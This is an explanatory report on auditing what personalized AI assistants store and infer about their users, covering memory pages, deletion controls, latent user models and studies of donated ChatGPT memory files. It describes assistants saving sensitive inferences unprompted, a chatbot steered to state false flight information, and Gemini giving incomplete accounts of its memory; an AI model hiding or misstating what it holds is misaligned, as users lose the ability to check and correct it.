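# Auditing what a personalized AI assistant has inferred about its user

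## What does an assistant hold about its user, and where?

An AI assistant is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) are the best-known examples, and all three now have *memory*, which carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. The user supplied some of that information, and the system inferred the rest. The *user model* is everything the assistant holds or assumes about the user, in whatever form. It includes the remembered information and whatever the language model assumes while writing a particular answer. ("Model" here means a picture of someone.) Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it only for the inferences that a language model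 makes about the user during their interaction.

Auditing a user model means inspecting it and judging it against some standard. No single file contains the model, so an auditor has to know where to look.

### How a model with no memory remembers

On its own, a language model retains nothing between requests. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, gives developers the example of a user who mentions being 27 in one request, which the model has no record of in the next. This is true even within a single chat, so Anthropic's documentation page *Messages examples* tells developers to resend the full conversation with every new message.

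Memory stretches the same trick across conversations. Software around the model stores text about the user, selects some of it, and places it in the *context*, which is all the text the model processes before it answers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) writes the dominant arrangement as a formula:

prompt = system instructions ⊕ serialize(f₁, …, f_N) ⊕ query

The f's are stored facts, "serialize" turns them into readable text, and ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. The prompt's length L grows roughly linearly with the number of facts N, so L ≈ L₀ + cN, where L₀ is the length of the instructions and the question and c is the average length of a fact. The context has a maximum length W, so at most about (W − L₀)/c facts fit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model with a 200,000-token context (tokens are words or pieces of words), that was about 7,400 short facts. A few years of chats plus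 a mailbox would exceed that limit, so some process has to choose what to include.

A language model often writes the facts down, following a set of instructions. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a memory tool called Mem0. The model is instructed to write self-contained notes on the person's career hopes, family planning, emotional states and mental health, with names and dates, using only the user's own messages. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces a prompt for the model that answers the user, which is instructed to draw on the retrieved memories naturally and not to restate or list them. This probably makes conversation smoother, but it also means that an answer can depend on a note without any visible sign. Both prompts come from research set-ups, and commercial assistants may word theirs differently.

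The stored text comes in two main forms. A *saved memory* is a short note that the user can read or delete. *Synthesized memory* is a profile that a background process writes and rewrites from many past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT moved from saved memories towards synthesized memory between 2024 and 2026.

### Stated facts and inferences

Marta, an invented user, asks her assistant for cheap meals that will keep her energy up on night shifts. A few weeks later she asks for a letter to her landlord explaining that the rent will be late.

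Marta has said that she works nights, wants cheap food and is late with her rent. These are *stated facts*. She has not said that she is poor, that she is a woman or that she works in a hospital. If the system concludes any of these, it has made an *inference*. Suppose Marta is a woman who works at an airport on a middling wage. She is saving for a deposit on a flat, and her rent is late because her bank blocked a transfer. Inferring that she has a low income would then be wrong, though reasonable given what she said.

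Stored memories can easily blur the difference between what a user said and what the assistant inferred. A careless paraphrase can turn "wants cheap meals" into "is on a tight budget", which looks just as factual. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of real ChatGPT memories, gives the example of an entry recording that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over big career decisions. The user may have written those words, or the system may have inferred the fear from a series of nervous questions. Someone would have to check the conversation to find out, because the entry doesn't show which happened.

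Dash and colleagues call a memory explicit when the user asked the system to save it and implicit when the system saved it unprompted. "Implicit" in this sense does not mean "inferred", because an unprompted memory can repeat word for word a fact the user stated.

### Five places where a user model can sit

A user model can exist in stored notes and profiles, in past chats and connected files, in the context assembled for one answer, in the model's activations, and in classifications that the provider keeps outside memory.

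Stored notes and profiles are the easiest to inspect, because they are text and the product shows at least part of them. Claude keeps short files by topic, which the user can open, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. ChatGPT shows a *memory summary*, a readable overview that may omit some of the synthesized memory. Marta's stored notes might include one on diet that reads "works night shifts, prefers inexpensive high-energy meals" and a line about a tight budget.

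Besides the notes, the system has the original conversations and often other personal material. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a search over past chats by *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software fetches relevant passages and adds them to the context. ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains, and Google lists Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube among the sources that Gemini's optional Personal Intelligence feature can use. In Marta's case, this material includes her landlord letter, with his name and the sum she owes. If she has connected her mailbox, it also includes her payslips, which would correct the guess about her income if the system ever fetched them. Even if this material contains no conclusions about her, the system can draw one from it when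 a question calls for it.

An assistant also holds information in the context for a single answer, which may combine notes, retrieved passages and details that appear on no memory page. The programmer Willison (2025) describes one such context in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. He asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, his home town, which he had not mentioned in the request. He then used a prompt that makes the model recite the profile in its context. The output contained paragraphs on his habits ("frequently cross-validates information"), as well as his device, the name on his account, his local hour and a tally that rated 30 of his last 121 messages as good interaction quality and 9 as bad. A recitation by the model is weaker evidence than a server log, though he recognised himself in it, and OpenAI has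 since rebuilt the system. Still, it shows how much can enter a context without the user seeing it. In Marta's case, the context might combine the landlord letter with the night-shift note, her first name and the fact that it is four in the morning.

*Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last list determines the odds for the next word. Activations are not written as sentences, and the model computes them again for each text.

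They can still carry assumptions about the user, and this part of the user model is called the *latent user model*. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research lab Transluce, gives the example of a person who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model answers in euros because it has assumed the person is French, though no note records this. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that small classifiers called probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an openly available chatbot model. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers edited its activations to represent a user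 of low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. So a latent assumption can change what the assistant presents as fact, not just its tone. For Marta, the activations might encode a low income and, from her name, a female user. This can happen within a single conversation, even with memory switched off.

Other systems that the provider runs on the same account also classify the user, outside the assistant's memory. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes one that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general topics, the times of day the person uses the product and the age of the account. Marta writes in the small hours, which is unusual, but OpenAI does not say how much weight this carries. She can see whether the system has classed her as under 18, but not why. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a store of ad history and topics, with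 its own settings page, on the plans that carry ads. If the user allows it, memories and past chats can help select ads, but clicks on ads do not enter memory. A topic such as "budget groceries" could therefore be attached to Marta's account without appearing among her memories.

Information moves between these places, but correcting it in one may not correct it in the others. If Marta deletes the line about her tight budget, the landlord letter is still in her chat history, and the model can infer the same thing from it again.

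### What an audit has to settle first

Auditing an assistant's user model can mean quite different things, depending on four choices the auditor makes.

The auditor must say who is inspecting (the user, an outside researcher, the developer or a regulator) and what access they have. Marta can see her settings pages and the assistant's answers. A researcher may have more, but Dash and colleagues point out that companies keep most profile data inside proprietary systems, so they used records that users had requested under European data protection law and then donated. Neither Marta nor the researcher can inspect activations unless anyone can download the model or the company gives them access. The auditor must also say which of the five places the inspection covers, because finding no problems in the stored notes is little evidence about the latent user model.

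The last choice is the standard, and here at least four are in use:

- Is the record *complete*? Does the page that Marta reads list everything the system has stored?
- Is it *true* of her?
- Is it *actually used*? A note can sit in storage for a year without entering a single context.
- Is it *appropriate* for the system to hold it, or to use it for this purpose?

Information about a user is often accurate but inappropriate to use. "Late with rent in March" is true and was useful for the letter, but it shouldn't affect an answer about which phone contract to choose. Anthropic applies a standard of appropriateness by having Claude leave health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory by default, even when the information is accurate. Anthropic also lets users switch these subjects on, since someone with a gluten allergy may be tired of repeating it. Users could therefore differ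 on whether an accurate note on Marta's diet is appropriate to keep.

Completeness is fairly well defined for stored notes, because the page can be compared with the store. It is much less clear for activations. Choi and colleagues concede that a model's "true" internal representation of an attribute may not be a well-defined object, so they settle for a representation that predicts how the model behaves, including after someone edits that representation.

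### What the model believes and what is true

Before anyone can check whether the assistant's picture of Marta is true, they have to establish what that picture contains. Researchers call its contents the model's *beliefs*, meaning the assumptions that shape its answers. Using the word this way doesn't require that a language model believe things as people do.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, focus on who the model takes the user to be, whether or not it is right. Choi and colleagues do the same because they want to explain the model's behaviour, and a mistaken assumption drives behaviour just as well as a correct one.

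Suppose Marta has a middling income, but her assistant's answers presuppose a low one. A tool that reads the assistant's latent user model and reports "low income" has described the model correctly, even though the description is false of Marta. If another tool reported "middling income", its report would match her payslips but wouldn't explain why the assistant keeps recommending inexpensive food such as lentils. Scoring both tools against her payslips would therefore favor the second, which is worse at identifying what the assistant has inferred.

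Scoring against beliefs requires a way to measure them. Holmov and colleagues give the model the conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability of each option, averaged over several orderings. Choi and colleagues instead ask ordinary follow-up questions whose answers depend on the attribute, such as "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" If the model suggests a dress, a second language model judges that the answer assumed a woman. The result is a *revealed belief*, the user attribute that the model's answers presuppose, whether or not it is true or the model would state it when asked. Revealed beliefs seem the better target for an audit, since the answers are what affect Marta, but they take more work to collect, and many questions reveal nothing about the attribute.

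They can also mislead. Choi and colleagues took real conversations, which give only subtle hints about the user, and asked Meta's Llama 3.1 to write a third-person story about that user. The main character was almost always female. The problem did not arise in their synthetic training data, where the evidence about the user is much clearer, but Marta's two requests give very little evidence of her gender. An answer that treats Marta as a woman may therefore reflect the model's default response to that question, not anything in her requests. Models have defaults for other attributes too, such as assuming that a user lives in the USA. To guard against these defaults in the training data, Choi and colleagues ask the same question with no information about the user and record the baseline probability of each attribute. They count a belief only if it is the most probable option and its probability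 exceeds that baseline by at least a small margin. The guess about Marta's gender could fail this test even if it is true and shows up in the answers.

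## What do memory pages show, and what do they leave out?

Marta could learn different things from ChatGPT's memory page depending on when she opened it. OpenAI has changed the system twice since 2024, and each change made more of the memory process run in the background.

### From a list of notes to a written profile

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes a list of saved memories. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. They could also read the list in the settings and delete any entry. From September 2024, ChatGPT also showed a notice in the chat whenever the list changed.

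Auditing was fairly simple at this stage, since each note was a separate line and the user could see when it was added. But the notes weren't linked to particular conversations, so a line about a tight budget didn't show what had prompted it. Notes also went out of date. OpenAI later admitted that the system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that such a note could remain after the trip was over.

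In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. A background process, the first version of what OpenAI calls Dreaming, went through the chat history and produced what the company called insights. Users could turn this off with a second switch, and OpenAI suggested asking ChatGPT what it remembered, but no page listed the insights. The profile that Willison extracted with a prompt dates from this period. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that ChatGPT treated the reporter as someone who doesn't care for lentils after the reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without them. The reporter doesn't dispute this, but it is still an inference, because a person can leave lentils out of one plan for many reasons.

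The current system dates from June 2026. Before then, Dreaming supplemented the saved memories, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to work alone. The new version can work without saved memories and writes a profile in prose. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as sorted under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. The system also revises the profile as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Paying users in the USA got it first. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories.

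This version introduced the memory summary, the first page where users could read about the synthesized memory. This is better than in 2025, when they had to ask the chatbot, but worse than the 2024 list in one respect, because a line of prose can change between two visits. OpenAI says that some plans include version history for saved memories. If Marta wants to know whether "prefers inexpensive meals" has turned into "is on a tight budget", her safest record is her own dated copy of the summary.

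Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that a user can take seconds to spot and delete a wrong fact they stated, whereas a wrong assumption by the system can affect every later answer and is the hardest thing to see. That seems right, although the article makes the old memory list sound more like the user's own work than it was, since ChatGPT could add notes unprompted from the start.

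### What each ChatGPT control does

On the memory summary page, Marta can correct the summary by typing into a text field or highlighting a passage. She can also add facts and specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up, and when. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources the product does not display individually. The company doesn't define "unsuitable". If the word covers sensitive subjects, which is a guess, the page would be least complete where a wrong inference could do the most harm. A line on the page is good evidence that ChatGPT holds that information, but Marta can't infer much from a detail's absence.

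Sources is a list that may appear under an answer. OpenAI introduced it alongside an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The list can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file, a connected email or a custom instruction (a standing direction the user writes). Marta can open an item, mark it as relevant or not, and in some cases correct or delete it.

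Sources helps show whether ChatGPT actually used a piece of information, which the summary can't do. Suppose Marta asks about phone contracts, gets only the cheapest ones, and finds her landlord letter under Sources. She learns that a letter about one late payment can affect the answer to a shopping question. If she finds nothing there, the letter may still have affected the answer, because OpenAI says that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. ChatGPT can also work remembered details into its web searches. A search for restaurants might include her diet or location, and the results would then look like a neutral list of what is nearby. Shared links don't include Sources, so a researcher who uses them to collect conversations from volunteers won't see it.

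"Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from. The information may also keep influencing answers. ChatGPT might stop mentioning Marta's budget but still recommend lentils because of it, and she would no longer have a visible sign of the assumption. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the control reduces this influence or only the mentions, so it's probably better not to use it until the audit is finished.

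A temporary chat in ChatGPT never creates or updates memories, but it may use existing ones. In 2024, temporary chats did not use memory at all. Now the user chooses before the conversation starts whether to include memories, custom instructions and plugins, and can't change that choice afterward. Someone who wants an answer that doesn't use the stored profile has to select "Unpersonalized". If they later save the chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may use it for personalization.

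Turning Memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns Memory on again. To turn Memory off and clear the profile, Marta would choose "Delete and turn off memory", which deletes the remembered information shown in the summary. The summary may not show everything, so some remembered information may not be deleted. On accounts with a separate switch for chat history, turning that switch off schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

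OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of personal context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned Memory off or is in a temporary chat. This may be justified, for example if someone is in danger, but OpenAI's help page doesn't describe a way for users to read that context.

### Removing one fact

Suppose Marta wants ChatGPT to lose the idea that she is on a tight budget. OpenAI's instructions would send her to all of these places:

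- The memory summary, where she deletes the line.
- Her saved memories, where a separate note may repeat it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a note that ChatGPT made from it.
- Her chats, including archived ones. Both the landlord letter and the request for cheap meals support the inference.
- Her Library, where ChatGPT keeps files, in case it holds a copy of the letter or a household budget.
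- Her connected apps. She can delete the relevant emails or disconnect Gmail, but disconnecting it does not delete past chats that already used its contents.

She should also check her custom instructions, since memory can draw on them. Her changes can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

This procedure suits stated facts better than inferences. OpenAI tells users to delete the chat where they first shared the information, but Marta never said that she was short of money. A search of her chats for "budget" might find nothing. She would have to guess which conversations led to the inference and delete a letter she may still need. Her next question about cheap food could then lead the assistant to the same inference.

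Correcting a false inference may therefore work better than deleting it. Marta could write in the summary that she earns a moderate wage and that her rent was late because the bank blocked a transfer. The profile would then be accurate, but ChatGPT would store more information about her finances than before she complained.

### What OpenAI's evaluations measure

OpenAI published three evaluations with the June 2026 release, and The Decoder reports the scores. One tests recall with prompts that the model can answer well only by using a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. The success rate was 41.5% for the 2024 system, 67.9% for the 2025 system and 82.8% for the new one. Another tests preferences, such as whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian dishes. That score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The third uses prompts whose correct answer depends on the passage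 of time, such as a request for dinner tonight from someone who has since flown home. That score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

All three measure whether the answers are useful, and none measures how complete the memory summary is. A completeness score would need a different calculation:

completeness = stored items that a reader can find on the page ÷ all stored items

Only someone with access to the store can count the denominator of that fraction. ChatGPT could score 100% on all of OpenAI's evaluations even if its summary page were empty.

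As OpenAI describes them, the evaluations start with something the user mentioned and check whether the answer takes it into account. They don't count false inferences either. For example, a system that remembered a user was vegetarian but also wrongly concluded that the user was poor would lose marks only if the mistake made its meal plan worse.

The recall score is still somewhat useful to an auditor. Even the new system failed on about one in six of those prompts, so ChatGPT may still have a fact stored even if its answer doesn't reflect it.

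### How other assistants compare

Anthropic makes a stronger claim for Claude's memory page than OpenAI does for its summary. The company says the page lists everything Claude remembers, and Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* directs users there to view memory exactly how Claude sees it. Marta could partly test this by comparing the page with her data export, which should contain all memory data. A mismatch would disprove the claim. She could take some reassurance from a match, but Anthropic produces both documents, and the same item could be missing from each.

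The same help page has a prompt that people moving to Claude can give their old assistant. It asks for every memory, unsummarized and with dates where available, and then for confirmation of whether the list is complete. Anyone can use the prompt as a quick audit, but the model generates the confirmation like any other text, without checking the database.

Other companies use different words for what their systems conclude. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* refers to "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from past chats. Meta says its assistant, Meta AI, saves details about a person on request or automatically. It says the assistant also uses the person's age and gender, along with interests based on their activity across Meta's products. That activity includes the ads they view, so some of what Meta AI assumes about a user may not come from any conversation with it.

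Microsoft has separate Copilot assistants for consumers and workplaces. It tells consumers to ask Copilot "What do you know about me?" to see its memories. For the workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft uses the word "inferences" for what the system has concluded from earlier chats.

| Assistant | What it saves or infers unprompted | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the user can export |
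|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from Anthropic | Topics it saves during chats; sensitive subjects only if the user opts in | A list of topics; links to past chats that an answer drew on | Edit or delete any topic, or ask in chat | All memory data |
| Gemini, from Google | Insights from past chats and, if the user opts in, from some connected apps | A memory summary, for eligible users | Add, correct or delete details | Account information; unclear whether the summary is included |
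| Meta AI, from Meta | Details from chats; interests based on activity elsewhere | A list of saved details; a notice when it grows | Delete details, in settings or by asking | Account information as HTML or JSON; unclear whether saved details are included |
| Copilot for consumers, from Microsoft | Details from conversations | Copilot's answer when asked | Edit or delete specific details | Unclear |
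| Microsoft 365 Copilot, from Microsoft | Inferences from past chats | Saved memories, in settings | Delete saved memories; clear inferences through a switch or an administrator | Unclear |

To remove a single wrong inference from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a user must either switch off personalization from chat history, which deletes all the inferences, or contact the IT administrator. An employee may not want to tell the IT department that Copilot has the wrong idea about their health. This may soon affect many more people, since a notice from Microsoft (2025), updated in September 2026, scheduled the general release of memory from chat history for the middle of that month.

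The products also differ in what happens to a memory when the user deletes the chat it came from. Claude keeps the memory, and Microsoft 365 Copilot does the same with saved memories. Google tells Gemini users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalization. Claude's older system, which a small number of organizations still have, rebuilds its summary every 24 hours and drops whatever came from deleted conversations, so a long-standing Claude user could easily assume that the current system does too. Meta warns that Meta AI may still refer to a saved detail after the user deletes it, if the detail came up in a recent chat.

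Gemini's memory summary is the newest of these pages. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported on 10 November that it sorts details into categories such as background, relationships and work, and includes a history of changes, which would help users follow their profile over time. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the USA, though Keverenge could open it in a browser from a free account elsewhere. Users also have to switch on Memory and a setting called Keep Activity, under which Google may use their chats to train its models and may have human reviewers read some of them. Anyone who keeps that setting off for privacy therefore can't read the summary.

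The next day, another journalist told Gemini to delete the fact that she had two cats, which she had earlier asked it to save (Ellis, 2026, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*). Gemini could no longer say how many cats she had, but it could still report that she had changed something about cats in her memory summary. This was a single trial on a harmless subject. If the same happened with a pregnancy or a debt, the record of the deletion would reveal most of what the user had tried to delete.

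Ellis also found that Gemini gives inconsistent answers when asked what it remembers and doesn't always reveal everything. That is a reason to be careful with the consumer version of Copilot, because Microsoft recommends that users find out what it remembers by asking it.

### Inferences held outside the memory page

ChatGPT's age prediction is the best documented of the classifications that providers keep outside memory. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists topics, hours of use, account age, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age as signals the system can use. An adult who gave a correct date of birth at sign-up can still end up in the under-18 group.

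When confidence is low or information is missing, the system defaults to the under-18 experience. This protects teenagers it might otherwise miss, but it also misclassifies more adults. OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction isn't perfect, but neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate.

When ChatGPT classifies a user as a teenager, it reduces graphic violence, romantic and sexual roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. If it took Marta for a teenager, her questions about eating on night shifts might get more guarded replies, and her memory summary might not show why.

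When a new prediction moves an account out of the adult experience, OpenAI emails the user and displays a prompt in ChatGPT inviting them to verify their age. But neither the message nor the account settings explain the prediction, so Marta couldn't reply that she writes at four in the morning because she works nights.

The user can prove her age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives either a date of birth or an age prediction, which suggests that a selfie can replace a guess based on her habits with one based on her face. After she verifies her age, OpenAI stops predicting it. This works, but it is far more burdensome than correcting a line of text and requires more sensitive data than the inference used.

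Age verification also isn't open to everyone. Adults whom an updated prediction has moved into the teen experience can verify at any time, but for others availability varies by account. The settings hide the option from accounts that the system already counts as adult, so adults who are correctly classed can't use it to stop OpenAI from estimating their age, although they can object by email. In late 2026, a fault in the mobile apps showed the option to people who weren't eligible. OpenAI advised them to open the verification page in a web browser to find out whether it would work.

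## What have researchers found in real memory files?

Only the user can open a memory page, so outside researchers need users to give them copies. The main evidence on real memory files comes from two collections of donated ChatGPT data.

### How data donation works

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the data donation study that produced the collection Dash and colleagues used. In a data donation study, people ask a company for their own records and pass them on to researchers. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants requested their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and uploaded it to the researchers' own website. They received $5 for their conversations and another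 $3 if they added other files. The researchers did not collect the file with each person's name, phone number and email address.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes the other collection, which came from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks, and participants exported their data with ChatGPT's own export feature. A script on each participant's machine removed names and contact details before the upload.

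Donation has a big advantage over asking people to chat for a study because participants wrote most of their messages before they knew a researcher would read them. The drawback is that the sample consists of people who do paid tasks online and will hand over their chat history for a few dollars. Someone with a secret in their chats would probably decline, so the donated files may understate how much sensitive material ChatGPT stores.

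Unlike the memory page, the exports also include the user message that triggered each memory. When ChatGPT saved a memory, it sent the text to an internal tool called "bio", which returned a short confirmation. Dash and colleagues searched for these confirmations, followed a link back to the text of the memory, and then found the user message just before it. This method finds entries as ChatGPT wrote them, so it may include notes that the user later deleted. It presumably misses notes from chats that no longer exist.

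### How many memories users asked for

Dash and colleagues examined 80 of the 300 participants and found 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, all from 65 people. They searched the messages that triggered these entries for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and detected a request to save for only 84 entries (4%).

Many of these unrequested entries still record facts the user stated. When the researchers typed "I prefer work life balance", for example, ChatGPT saved "User prefers work-life balance". OpenAI's help page at the time said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, but it also described saved memories as details users had directly told ChatGPT to remember.

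Garimella's larger analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 entries from 766 people in the four-country collection and found signs of a request in an even smaller share, 0.6%.

The different countries are unlikely to explain this, given a third analysis. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied the same 766 people and got 4.64%, close to the figure from Dash and colleagues. Like them, Zaman and Hoque searched the user's message for request words, but they added Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases and allowed for misspellings. Garimella appears to have had a language model label the saved notes instead. That would miss most requests, because a note that reads "User is vegetarian" looks the same whether or not the user said "remember that".

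Zaman and Hoque also counted differently, grouping the entries by conversation into 7,051 logs, but this can't explain the whole gap. Their 4.64% is about 327 logs. Even if each of those logs contained only one requested entry, those entries would make up 2.7% of Garimella's 12,112 entries, more than four times his share.

Searching for words can both overcount and miss requests. If Marta asked which store sells cheap lentils, the word "store" could count as a request to save something. "From now on, keep your answers short" is a request, but it contains none of the terms that Dash and colleagues list. Those terms are all English, while 30 of their 65 participants mainly used other languages. The true share of memories that users asked for is probably closer to 4% than 0.6%, but it is very small on any of these counts.

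### What the entries contain

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every memory entry using definitions from the GDPR. It labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data, such as names, addresses and details of someone's economic or social identity. It labeled 7% as containing special-category data, which includes health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Of the 65 people with memory entries, 59 had at least one with personal data and 35 had at least one with special-category data. Health was by far the most common special category.

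OpenAI said at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details proactively. The 28% is weak evidence against this, because a first name counts as personal data and many users want the assistant to know theirs. The 7% is stronger evidence. Both numbers are rough, though. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, and their labels matched each other 88% of the time but matched the model's only 74% of the time.

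GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of entries, meaning that they referred to what someone wants, intends, feels, believes, perceives or knows, or used figurative language. Most of this content was not very intimate. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a desire, and the labelling instructions counted preferences as desires, so the note about work-life balance would qualify. Another entry recorded that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Only 153 entries, about 7% of all entries, recorded an emotion, such as loneliness. The labels for psychological content were more reliable, as the human annotators agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time.

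Garimella describes about 65% of the entries in his collection as mundane, with nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. He counted 84 entries (0.7%) from 46 people as highly sensitive, but his category is much narrower than the GDPR's. It covers things like passwords, medical records, addiction, domestic violence and financial distress. One entry held the username and password for a student's database. Another listed six medicines, most with their doses, and a third recorded missed mortgage payments and the threat of losing the home.

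Garimella used GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, for all of his labelling. He spot-checked the labels, which he warns "may not be fully correct", but gives no rate of agreement with human annotators. His examples are good evidence that ChatGPT has stored such things, but his percentages are less certain than those from Dash and colleagues, despite his larger sample.

Zaman and Hoque looked only for health information and report finding it in 41% of their logs. That figure is hard to accept because most of those logs contained only an age, gender or occupation, and the model that labelled them also scored 82% of all logs as containing no personal health data. The researchers reviewed 200 of the model's labels and judged 94% of them correct, but this doesn't remove the inconsistency. They also counted 135 logs, or about 2%, that mentioned stigmatized conditions such as mental illness or drug use,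 and this result is easier to interpret.

### Other people in the file, and entries that add up

A memory file also describes people who have never used the account. Garimella found identifying information about someone other than the user in 703 entries (5.8%), which came from 205 users, more than a quarter of his sample. The entries included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, former partners' behavior and colleagues' opinions of the user.

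A user can't solve this problem by checking their own page. Suppose ChatGPT saved a note that Marta's landlord is harassing her over the rent, and included his name. Marta might think the note is accurate and useful, while her landlord might call it false. But he doesn't know it exists and has no page where he can correct it.

Entries can also reveal more together than separately. Garimella gives the example of three notes: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is pregnant with their second child. Each note fits many people, but all three together might fit only one. Someone who reviews their memory page line by line could judge every line harmless and still leave a file that identifies them.

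To estimate how common this is, Garimella used GPT-5 to assess the combined entries of each of the 577 people with at least three memories. It rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 13 people, or 2.3%, at high risk. These ratings are a model's estimates, and Garimella doesn't report trying to identify anyone. The files may also have looked safer than the originals because a script removed names and contact details before upload.

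### Do the entries match what users said?

Dash and colleagues conclude that memories faithfully represent most conversations, and their abstract states that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. The 84% is actually an average of word overlap, which they calculated for each entry like this:

overlap = words of the entry that also appear in the comparison text ÷ all words of the entry

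On average, 84% of the words in an entry appeared somewhere in the comparison text. This overlap doesn't show that 84% of entries were accurate, or that any particular entry was.

The result also depends heavily on which text a memory entry is compared with. The researchers used four texts and had GPT-4o rate how well each one supported the entry, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

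| Comparison text | Average word overlap | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering message | 47% | 3.41 |
| The user's messages in that conversation so far | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memories already saved from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memories from earlier conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

Only the first two rows compare the entry with the user's words alone. The increase from 63% to 84% comes from adding notes that ChatGPT itself had written.

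Such an increase can mean little, as one of the paper's examples illustrates. A participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Only one of the entry's three words, "Nirvana", appears in the message, so the overlap is 33%. If the file already contained "User likes hiking", all three words would appear in the comparison text and the overlap would be 100%, but there would be no new evidence that the participant likes Nirvana rather than, say, wanting to make a playlist for a friend.

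The judge model's ratings are better evidence because they measure whether each entry followed from the text. With the fullest comparison text, the model rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported (including the Nirvana entry) and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 ratings, ten at each score. They agreed with each other 99% of the time and with the model about 94% of the time.

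These ratings are also the best available estimate of how much of a saved-memory file is inference. Roughly three quarters of the entries repeat something the user said, and the rest go at least somewhat beyond it. Participants with memories had about 32 entries each, so if the weakly supported or unsupported entries were spread evenly, a typical file would contain about three of them.

The judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It did not see files that participants had uploaded, so it could call an entry unsupported when the information came from an attached CV. Its instructions also allowed it to treat earlier memories as evidence, so one error could support the next. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly saves that Marta is on a tight budget. When she later asks about phone contracts, it saves that she needs a cheap one because money is short. A judge that reads the first note could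 reasonably rate the second as a paraphrase. This probably doesn't happen often enough to change the overall result, since adding all the earlier memories raised the average score only from 4.11 to 4.25, but it still matters for a user whose memory contains such an error.

Dash and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up fairly well as a claim about conversations, though the 84% is the wrong number to cite for it. The researchers compared the entries with the chats, not with the participants' own accounts of themselves, so they did not test whether the entries were true. An entry can match a chat and still be wrong about the user, because people ask questions for their children, invent characters and change their minds.

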